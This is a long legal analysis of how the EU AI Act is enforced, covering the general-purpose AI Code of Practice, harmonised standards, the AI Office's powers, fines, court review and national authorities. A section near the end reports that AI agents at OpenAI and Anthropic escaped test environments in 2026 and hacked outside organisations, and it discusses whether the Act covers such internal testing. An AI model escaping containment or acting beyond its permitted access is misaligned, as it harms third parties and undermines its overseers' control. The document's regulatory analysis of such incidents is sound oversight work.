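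The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. One copyright measure commits a company to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs when it collects text from the web. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to Commission guidelines that PPC Land (2025) reprinted.

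#### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest overreach, and that no Chinese company was on the first list.

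Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is evidence against the literal accusation, although companies that refuse do take on more work.

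#### What a signature changes

The Act binds both signatories and non-signatories. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other providers must do so by alternative adequate means. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission focuses its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code and promises them more trust. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that chapter. xAI, for example, must demonstrate compliance with its transparency and copyright duties in another way.

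The signature must come from someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. The Act provides no fine for breaking the Code itself, so the Commission would have to show that the company had breached one of the Act's own duties. It would then have to take the company's commitments under the Code into account when setting the fine. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were expected to receive smaller fines, but the Commission had not fined any model provider when he wrote.

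The Code also affects companies that did not sign. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, concluded in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects each provider to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If he is right, the AI Office uses the chapters to assess even providers that rejected them.

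The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the Code's commitment on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the commitment like a statute, by its wording, context and purpose, applies general principles of EU law such as proportionality, and turns the result into a checklist for companies. Because providers must read the Code this way, it is close to a legal text in practice, although it is voluntary.

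#### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Under the original Act, the Commission could approve a code of practice by an implementing act, giving it general validity throughout the EU. The AI Omnibus removed that power. According to Recital 41 in the text from the Council of the European Union, codes have limited legal effect and, in particular, do not grant a presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

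Under a presumption of conformity, the AI Office would have to accept that a company following the Code complies with the Act unless it could prove otherwise. Without one, following the Code is evidence of compliance, which the AI Office can still find insufficient. The difference may be small in routine supervision, since the Commission has already found the Code adequate and would have to explain a change of view. It would matter more in a dispute over a kind of risk that the drafters did not foresee.

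National courts have no direct role in enforcing the Code, but a judge in a damages case could use it as evidence of what a careful developer does, without having to treat it as conclusive.

#### The code on AI-generated content

A second code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. It has one section for providers of generative systems and another for organisations that use them, and the European Commission invites companies that do both to sign both sections. More than 180 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That is far more than signed the Code for general-purpose models, though far more organisations produce synthetic images or text than train such models.

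If the Commission finds the content code inadequate, it can adopt common rules by an implementing act. The signatories therefore negotiated knowing that the Commission could replace their text with its own.

### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a voluntary technical specification that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the work falls mainly to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. Experts, many of them acting on behalf of companies, draft the text in committees, and the national bodies vote on it.

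Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, provided the standard's reference has been published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. If a standard specified how to test the accuracy of hiring software and a provider followed it, a market surveillance authority that doubted the software's accuracy would have to show that the software fell short of the Act. A provider that had ignored the standard would have to demonstrate the software's accuracy without the presumption.

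Whether a product needs an outside check before sale can also depend on standards. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3) as amended, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may do so only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Otherwise it needs an independent assessor. Applying these standards or specifications is formally optional, but it may save a company months of external testing.

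#### The delays

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write the AI standards by April 2025. These negotiated standards were meant to help companies apply the law, but they were not ready on time, which was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

The new dates are fixed, so another delay in the standards would not move them. A provider of credit-scoring software would have to comply by 2 December 2027 with or without a standard. If the standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" by implementing act, and these give the same presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also adds to the standard-setters' workload by requiring the Commission to request, without undue delay, documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product law together.

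#### *James Elliott* and the status of standards in court

Two judgments of the Court of Justice settled how far a text by a private body can count as EU law. The first concerned a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction had built with crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the builder blamed pyrite, a mineral in the rock that swells when exposed to moisture. It sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a harmonised standard.

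In *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards in preliminary rulings. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal, because the Commission requests the standard and supervises its development, and the underlying legislation gives it legal effects. A national court can therefore refer a question about a harmonised AI standard to the Court of Justice, as it could about an article of the AI Act.

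The Court limited the standard's effect on the contract. The presumption exists so that products can circulate freely in the EU, and it did not oblige the Irish judges to treat the rock as merchantable under Irish sales law. The same reasoning should apply to AI. If a bank buys a fraud-detection system that meets every harmonised standard but misses most fraud, the bank could still sue the seller, and meeting the standards would not decide the case.

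#### *Public.Resource.Org* and free access

Standards organisations usually sell their texts and claim copyright in them. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect copyright, and the General Court upheld the refusal.

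The Court of Justice overturned both decisions in March 2024 (C-588/21 P). It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court did not decide whether the standards are protected by copyright. Someone harmed by an AI system should now be able to obtain the relevant standard from the Commission free of charge and check whether the provider followed it.

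The two rulings let judges and citizens use standards more like legislation. They did not change who writes the standards, which raises a separate question about influence and accountability.

### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

A voluntary commitment can have consequences under general law that its drafters did not provide for. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader misleads consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect consumers' decisions. An app that advertised its adherence to the code on AI-generated content but left its images unmarked could meet that test. The Paris Call's promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" almost certainly could not.

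Contracts are a simpler way to make standards binding. A hospital can require its supplier to follow a named standard, and a civil court can award damages if the supplier does not. The AI Office can also make a company's promises binding, as described earlier.

Legislators set the duties and penalties in the AI Act, negotiated codes and standards supply much of the technical detail, and the Commission can write common rules itself if the negotiators fail. This makes the Act's codes and standards stronger than the Paris Call, although companies are formally free to ignore all of them.

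| Instrument | Who agrees to it | Whom it binds | Use in a national court | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation, such as the AI Act | Parliament and Council | Everyone within its scope, in all member states | Judges must apply it; individuals can rely on rules with direct effect | Fines, orders and private claims |
| Framework Convention | States and the EU | Nobody until it enters into force; then its parties | Probably only as a guide to interpretation | Talks between parties; inside the EU, a possible Commission case against a member state |
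| Paris Call | Governments, companies and non-profits | Nobody in law | None directly | Public criticism |
| Global AI pact | No text yet | Depends on its form | Depends on its wording | Open |
| 2023 proposal for codes of conduct (not adopted) | Model developers | Model developers | Little to apply | No sanctions at first |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Providers that sign | No legal duties beyond the Act | Evidence of careful conduct | Loss of easier proof of compliance; a fine only for breaching the Act |
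| Harmonised standard | National standards bodies | Nobody directly | Judges can interpret it and refer questions to the Court of Justice | Loss of the presumption of conformity |

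## Enforcement by the European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office works under two sets of rules. The model rules cover companies that develop general-purpose models, and the system rules cover certain AI systems, mostly those of large technology companies. OpenAI is subject to both because it develops GPT models and offers ChatGPT, a system that runs on them. The Office's powers under the two sets overlap a good deal, but only the system rules let officials search a company's offices, and smaller companies face lower maximum fines under the system rules.

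### The rules for general-purpose models

#### Supervision and complaints

Only the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers, and it must entrust this work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal's *Article 88*). A national authority therefore cannot fine a company for failing to publish a summary of its training content, but it can ask the Commission to step in when the authority's own work requires it. For example, if the Dutch authority is investigating high-risk hiring software built on an American model and cannot get the information it needs about that model, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3). The AI Office must then supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

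The AI Office also monitors providers without waiting for a request, including by checking whether they follow codes of practice (Future of Life Institute, *Article 89*). The same article gives downstream providers (companies that build their systems on someone else's model) a right to complain. For example, a Lisbon start-up could complain if its supplier refused to document what a model can and cannot do. The European Commission asks complainants to explain why they qualify and to give reasons, with evidence where possible (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Complainants cannot remain anonymous, but people who work with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

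Unlike downstream providers, ordinary users and rights holders have no formal right to complain to the AI Office about breaches of the model duties in Articles 53 to 55. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises and excludes those breaches. A novelist who believes that a developer ignored her copyright opt-out can still write to the AI Office, but she does not have the standing of a complainant. When a downstream provider's complaint starts a case, the Commission must hear the provider's views before closing it.

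The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also send it a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert allows the AI Office to use its powers but does not require it to.

#### Information requests and model evaluations

Most cases will probably start with a request for documents. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that providers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider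 remains responsible if the answer is wrong or misleading.

The AI Office can also test the model itself after consulting the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation to check compliance where the documents were insufficient. It also allows one to investigate systemic risk at EU level, without the AI Office having to show that the documents were insufficient.

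The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Evaluators can receive the same access as the provider's own employees, including the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is sensible, since a company that knew the tests could train its next model to pass them.

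The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically exclude an expert, but this criterion could further shrink a small pool of candidates, because many of the organisations that have tested frontier models did so under agreements with the developers. Providers can object to an expert whom they consider unqualified or not independent.

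#### Corrective measures

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its basic duties (such as documentation and copyright policy), to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. These measures are worded as "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Even if a developer's own safety report describes an alarming risk, the AI Office must evaluate the model before the Commission can request these measures. The power to withdraw a model does not depend on such an evaluation, though withdrawal must still be necessary and appropriate. Withdrawal would be less effective for a model whose weights anyone can download, because copies would remain in circulation.

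A provider can avoid such measures by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. The Commission can then make those commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures on a preliminary finding of a breach, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. Articles 88 to 94 do not mention interim measures, and an implementing act may not add to the law that it carries out, so a provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Commission could reply that it may already restrict a model's availability under Article 93, and that urgency only changes the order of the steps. Since an interim order could cost a company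 months of sales, the first one will probably lead to a lawsuit.

#### Fines and the provider's rights

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider that breaches its duties, fails to answer a request properly, does not take a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access for an evaluation. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

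Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and experts whom the provider names can normally read the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal documents, but they may not share it with the provider.

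Article 94 adds the general rights that EU product law gives to companies, which a recital of the Act refers to (reproduced on Springlex, an unofficial online edition). They include the right to know the exact grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, to have at least ten working days to comment before it takes effect.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information about the conduct restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time spent in court.

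Article 101 names the factors for setting "the fine or periodic penalty payment", but it neither empowers the Commission to impose periodic penalties on model providers nor sets a ceiling for them. Periodic penalties are daily payments that pressure a company until it complies. Because the rules for AI systems expressly provide for them, a model provider that received one would have a good argument that the penalty lacked a legal basis.

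### The rules for AI systems

#### Which systems the AI Office supervises

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the amended Article 75 gives the AI Office sole authority over two groups. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model when one company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. ChatGPT is in this group, but a legal assistant that a Belgian start-up builds on OpenAI's model is not. The original Act required the model and the system to come from the same provider, so a corporate group could have changed supervisors by moving its chatbot to a sister company.

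The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A chatbot inside Instagram would be covered even if it ran on another company's model.

The AI Office has authority over deployers only if they belong to the same undertaking as the provider. If a hospital in Lyon uses ChatGPT to answer patients, the French authorities supervise the hospital and the AI Office supervises OpenAI. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU institutions' own use of AI.

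Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even when the model and the system come from one group:

- systems related to products under the EU laws listed in the Act's first annex, such as medical devices and toys
- systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, where specialised national supervisors are responsible
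- systems that help judges to research or decide cases

These exceptions do not apply to AI in very large platforms. Recital 32 in the Council of the European Union's text makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point for that AI, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. Information gathered under one law can be used under the other only if the company agrees, so a company can slow down the exchange between two teams of the same institution.

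The AI Office is also responsible for pre-market checks of these systems where the Act requires an outside assessor. Among the listed high-risk uses, this currently applies only to biometric systems. Private testing bodies must carry out the checks on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays. If a certified system later proved unlawful, the AI Office would be investigating a product that had passed a check done for the Commission.

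#### How national authorities can trigger a case

Suppose the Spanish authority suspects that a chatbot on a very large platform does not tell users that it is a machine. The authority cannot fine the provider, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and identifies the rules at issue. The AI Office must reply within four months, either saying that it will use its powers or explaining why it will not.

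The AI Office must also share information with national authorities. Providers of high-risk systems under its supervision report serious incidents to the Office, which must promptly forward the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. Before the Office bans or recalls a system, it must notify the authorities of the markets concerned.

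#### Requests and inspections

Under Article 75a, the AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority and some additional ones. It can use them on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it formally opens an investigation.

The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by decision. The company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. A decision obliges the company to reply and must mention the company's right to go to the EU courts. The AI Office can also order a company to give access to a system, explain how it works and keep relevant documents.

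During an inspection, officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, using the police if necessary. A national judge may first have to authorise the search. The power covers only premises in the EU. Officials could search an American developer's office in Dublin or Paris but not its headquarters in San Francisco, where the engineers who built the system are more likely to work. For such companies, access to the system will often be more useful than an inspection.

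#### Commitments, findings and penalties

A company under investigation can offer commitments, as a model provider can. If the AI Office makes them binding, it closes the case but can reopen it if the facts change, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied incomplete or misleading information. Breaking a binding commitment is itself punishable.

Before adopting a decision against a company, the AI Office sends it preliminary findings, explains the measures it is considering and hears its response. The decision can find a breach, order the company to end it within a reasonable period and impose a fine. The AI Office must publish the decision, including the company's name and the penalty. If it finds no grounds for such a decision, it must formally close the case.

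The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties to force a company to comply, up to 5 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €30 billion, average daily turnover is about €82 million, so the limit is about €4.1 million a day. Refusing an inspection for a month could cost it more than €120 million, in addition to any fine.

### The size of the fines

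The rules for AI systems carry the same maximum fines that national authorities apply under Article 99. Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024), a law firm's chart, lists these as 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices, 3 per cent or €15 million for most other breaches, and 1 per cent or €7.5 million for misleading information. The limit is normally the higher of the two figures.

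For a company with turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or €900 million. For a company with turnover of €100 million, 3 per cent is €3 million, so the fixed maximum of €15 million applies instead. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

A smaller company may fare better under the system rules, which cap fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two figures. The AI Omnibus extended this cap to "small mid-caps", broadly companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million, except for prohibited practices. Article 101 contains no such reduction. The last column of the table assumes a company with 400 employees, which is too large to be medium-sized but qualifies as a small mid-cap.

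| Breach | General ceiling | Turnover of €30 billion | Turnover of €100 million, 400 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach under the model rules, including misleading answers | 3% or €15 million | €900 million | €15 million |
| Prohibited practice | 7% or €35 million | €2.1 billion | €35 million |
| Most other breaches of the system rules | 3% or €15 million | €900 million | €3 million |
| Misleading information about a system | 1% or €7.5 million | €300 million | €1 million |

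A young company that trains its own model could therefore be fined 15 per cent of its annual turnover for a documentation failure, but at most 3 per cent for the same kind of failure concerning a system. The Commission must keep every fine proportionate, so the gap is likely to be smaller in practice. The legislators may have overlooked Article 101 when they extended the relief to mid-caps.

The maximum fine also depends on whose turnover counts. Article 99 refers to the "undertaking", which in EU competition law includes a parent company that controls the offender. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover. If a developer with turnover of €100 million belonged to a group with €30 billion, the maximum would be €15 million based on the developer's turnover and €900 million based on the group's. The Commission will probably prefer to use the group's turnover, and the EU courts would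 have to settle any dispute.

### Review by the General Court and the Court of Justice

A company has two months, plus ten days for distance, to challenge an AI Office decision before the General Court. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misread the law or misused its powers. If the judges agree, they annul the decision, and the Commission may adopt a new one that avoids the error. When a decision rests on a complex technical assessment, EU judges traditionally check whether the facts are accurate and the reasoning holds, but don't replace the Commission's assessment with their own, so a company that merely disagrees with the AI Office's evaluation of its model would have a difficult case.

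The courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, however, so judges can decide for themselves what amount is appropriate and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In a competition case over Google's Android operating system, the General Court annulled part of the Commission's findings in 2022 and reduced the fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. Judges seldom increase a fine, but the possibility gives a company some reason to hesitate before contesting a lenient one.

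Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, which can examine whether the General Court misread Article 55, for example, but does not rehear the evidence about a model's risks. The Android judgment came more than four years after the Commission's decision, so a final ruling on the first AI fine could take years.

Challenging a decision in court does not suspend it. A provider ordered to withdraw a model must do so while the case runs, unless the President of the General Court grants a suspension. To get one, the provider must present a plausible case and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost revenue alone rarely meets this test because it can be compensated.

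Preliminary findings usually cannot be challenged in court, since they only prepare a decision. Under Article 263 TFEU, anyone other than the company a decision addresses must show that it concerns them directly and individually, and judges interpret this narrowly. A user who sued because they thought the AI Office had accepted weak commitments from a chatbot company would almost certainly fail.

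### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". The title resembles the voluntary type of request under the rules for AI systems, but Article 91 makes no such distinction and obliges model providers to answer, so a reply is probably mandatory. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties under Article 55. The AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

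Commissioner Virkkunen described the requests in two speeches in October. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions concern security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. On security, the AI Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

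That question arose because, in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that they had received requests, and a Commission spokesperson has since confirmed it.

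The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December based on people familiar with the matter. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises that report. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced neither proceedings nor a fine.

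The AI Office can request information, evaluate models and ask for corrective measures before opening proceedings. Opening proceedings is the formal step towards a fine, and the Commission must close them by decision if it finds no grounds for one. The rules set no deadline for reaching a result. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act came almost two years after it opened proceedings, and at that pace the first fine under the AI Act would not come before late 2028.

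The AI Office's known requests all concern models. No investigation under Article 75a appears to be public, but the AI Office has had these powers for only a few months and the high-risk rules do not apply yet. For now, it can enforce the prohibitions and transparency duties against the systems it supervises.

### Whether the Act covers internal testing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during tests, and the companies have a serious argument that the Act does not cover tests. Constantin reports that lawyers consider the tests exempt as research. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* supports this view, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. The definition of a provider also depends on placing a model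 on the market, so on this reading a developer has no duties for a model it has not released.

The exclusion ends when a model is released, so it matters which models were running. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models were involved, including Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already available in the EU, the definition would cover it, and using it in a test would not remove it from the Act. If a model was unreleased, the AI Office needs another argument for applying the Act.

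The AI Office could argue from Article 55 that some duties apply before a model is released. The article requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks from developing those models, as well as from their sale and use. If this duty covered only released models, the word "development" would be nearly redundant. Companies could answer that the word still has a purpose, because a mistake during development can cause harm after release. But according to the European Commission's FAQ, the Act also requires a company to notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release.

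Another argument relies on recital 97, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) summarises. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, even if only for its own use. Purely internal processes are exempt, but only if the model does not pose systemic risk. In the earlier example of a firm that writes ordinary software with an unreleased system, a frontier model behind that system may therefore already count as placed on the market. A safety test in a closed environment is harder to describe as putting a system into service. A recital also only helps to interpret the articles and cannot override their definitions.

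According to Stanciuc's summary, people familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would shift the focus from the test to the company's safety process. Both OpenAI and Anthropic already need a working process because they have advanced models on the EU market and have signed the Code of Practice. If an agent could escape because the company had underestimated what its models could do, the same mistake might affect its released models.

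Two other difficulties have received less attention. The first is that Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level and both developers are American, which may be why the Commission asked whether the hacks had affected organisations based in the EU. The second is that OpenAI disclosed its incident in July 2026, after the duties for model providers took effect but before the power to fine them did on 2 August. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence, and the Court of Justice has applied this principle to competition fines. The AI Office may therefore have to prove a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that the company did not correct.

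The AI Office seems to have a good case where a released model was involved and a weak one where an unreleased model ran only in tests. Its case is somewhere in between where an unreleased model was used internally for ordinary work. These doubts do not make the information requests unlawful, because the AI Office has to know which models were running, and for what purpose, to tell whether the Act applies.

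If the lawyers are right, a company could give an unreleased model access to the internet for months without any duty under the Act to assess the risks to others. Other laws on hacking and damages would still apply, but mostly after harm had occurred. If the Commission is right, the EU would be supervising safety work in Californian laboratories on products that nobody in Europe can buy yet. The legislators wanted to protect research from the Act and to have developers control the risks of the most powerful models from an early stage, and the text does not fully reconcile these aims.

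The courts may not rule on internal testing soon, because the case would end without a judgment if the companies offered stricter containment and the Commission made the offer binding. Stricter containment would probably do more good in the short term than a judgment several years later, but other developers would still not know where the limit is.

### Staff and resources

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan. This figure excludes some enforcement staff, such as lawyers in other units, but it is still small for the task. The Code of Practice has 21 full signatories, so the unit has fewer than two people per signatory, and it must also evaluate models from companies that did not sign. Testing one frontier model thoroughly could occupy a large part of the team for weeks.

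The AI Omnibus added a rule that the AI Office must receive adequate resources, and under recital 29 the office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But the rule applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure" and sets no figure. Parliament and the Council decide the budget each year, and a company that waits too long for a decision cannot use this rule to make them spend more.

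The AI Office can supplement its staff by appointing outside experts and, in cases about AI systems, by asking national authorities to investigate on its behalf. When a system breaks the rules, the Office can also charge the company the full cost of its supervision, including staff. The rules on AI models contain no similar provision, although investigations of frontier models are likely to be the most expensive. Fines under Article 75c do not fund the Office directly, because they go into the general EU budget.

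## Enforcement by national authorities and appeals against them

National authorities supervise most AI systems and nearly all of the organisations that use them, since these fall outside the AI Office's remit. Software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or helps a doctor read a scan is usually supervised by an authority in a country where the provider sells it.

### The authorities

Article 70 requires every member state to have two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that test certain high-risk systems before sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market. Its main powers, according to Marcelin, are requesting documents, evaluating systems and imposing fines. Each state must make one market surveillance authority its single point of contact and tell the Commission which one it is, according to the text in Mishcon de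 Reya's *Article 70*.

Member states have wide discretion over how they organise enforcement. According to the Future of Life Institute, Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. But under Article 74 of the AI Act, authorities that already check products such as toys also check the AI in them, and financial supervisors normally handle the AI that banks use in financial services.

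Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), has been in force since 29 July 2026. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, responsible for every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. The financial supervisor BaFin and the product safety authorities remain responsible for their own fields. The 16 federal states supervise AI in their own public bodies, such as schools and police forces.

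The Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial, but lawyers disagree about how independent they must be. Hungary made a government minister its market surveillance authority, which is hard to reconcile with even a modest reading of the requirement. In Germany, only a special chamber for AI in policing, migration, justice and elections has "complete independence", and its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) reports doubts in the legislative process about whether this arrangement is independent enough. The rule for tax offices seems to provide even less independence. The Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement before it acts against a federal tax authority, and if the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case against its own administration.

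### A case against a recruitment tool

The high-risk rules for recruitment software apply from 2 December 2027, so this example begins in early 2028. A Munich company launches a tool that ranks job applications and sells it to employers in Germany, Poland and Spain. A rejected engineer complains that it ranks women below men with the same qualifications. The tool runs on another company's model, so the AI Office has no authority over it and the case goes to the Bundesnetzagentur.

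#### Collecting evidence

Under Article 74, the company must give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data it used to train and test the tool. It must hand over the source code only if the authority gives reasons for its request, needs the code to assess compliance, and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

The authority can investigate without relying on what the company provides. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, lets officials obtain a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. German law allows them to do this remotely through a programming interface. They could therefore pose as an employer and submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

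Under Article 77, as amended by the AI Omnibus, an equality body can also request the evidence from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. In the Council of the European Union's text, the legislators added that such bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly.

#### Evaluating the tool

Article 79 requires the authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. As Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* shows, the Act takes its definition of risk from Regulation 2019/1020, under which the possible harm must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. A tool that systematically ranks women lower would almost certainly meet this definition.

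The company might reply that its tool is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so it could not apply to a tool that scores candidates on their personal characteristics. Article 80 lets the authority check a claim to this exemption and order the provider to comply if the claim is wrong. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules also faces a fine.

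#### Correction, withdrawal and notice to other states

If the authority finds a breach, it must order the company to correct the tool, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. Retraining and retesting a machine-learning model can take longer than the three-week time limit, so a company without a quick fix may have to withdraw the tool while it works on a correction.

The tool is also on sale in Poland and Spain, so the Bundesnetzagentur must tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered. Under the German law, this notice goes through the federal institute for occupational safety. The company must then correct the tool everywhere in the EU, including in countries whose authorities have never examined it.

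If the company does not act, the authority imposes provisional measures, as the European Commission's *Article 79* explains. The authority can ban or restrict the tool in Germany and must notify the other states again, which starts the period for objections.

| Step | Article | Time limit | If the system breaks an Article 5 prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | 79(2) | 15 working days at most | The same |
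| Other authorities or the Commission object to the national measure | 79(8) | 3 months from the notice | 30 days |
| Commission decides whether the measure is justified | 81(1) | 6 months from the notice | 60 days |

If nobody objects in time, the German measure counts as justified under the Act, and the other authorities must restrict the tool in their own markets without undue delay. One authority's unopposed measure can therefore remove a system from the whole EU. The procedure is efficient, but it depends on the other authorities having the staff to read the notices.

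Suppose instead that the Polish authority objects because it tested the tool and found no bias. Article 81 then requires the Commission to consult the German authority and the company, evaluate the ban and decide whether it is justified. If it is, every member state must take the tool off its market. If not, Germany must lift the ban. If the Commission finds that the company followed a harmonised standard and that the standard was at fault, the ban stands and the Commission starts a separate procedure to review the standard.

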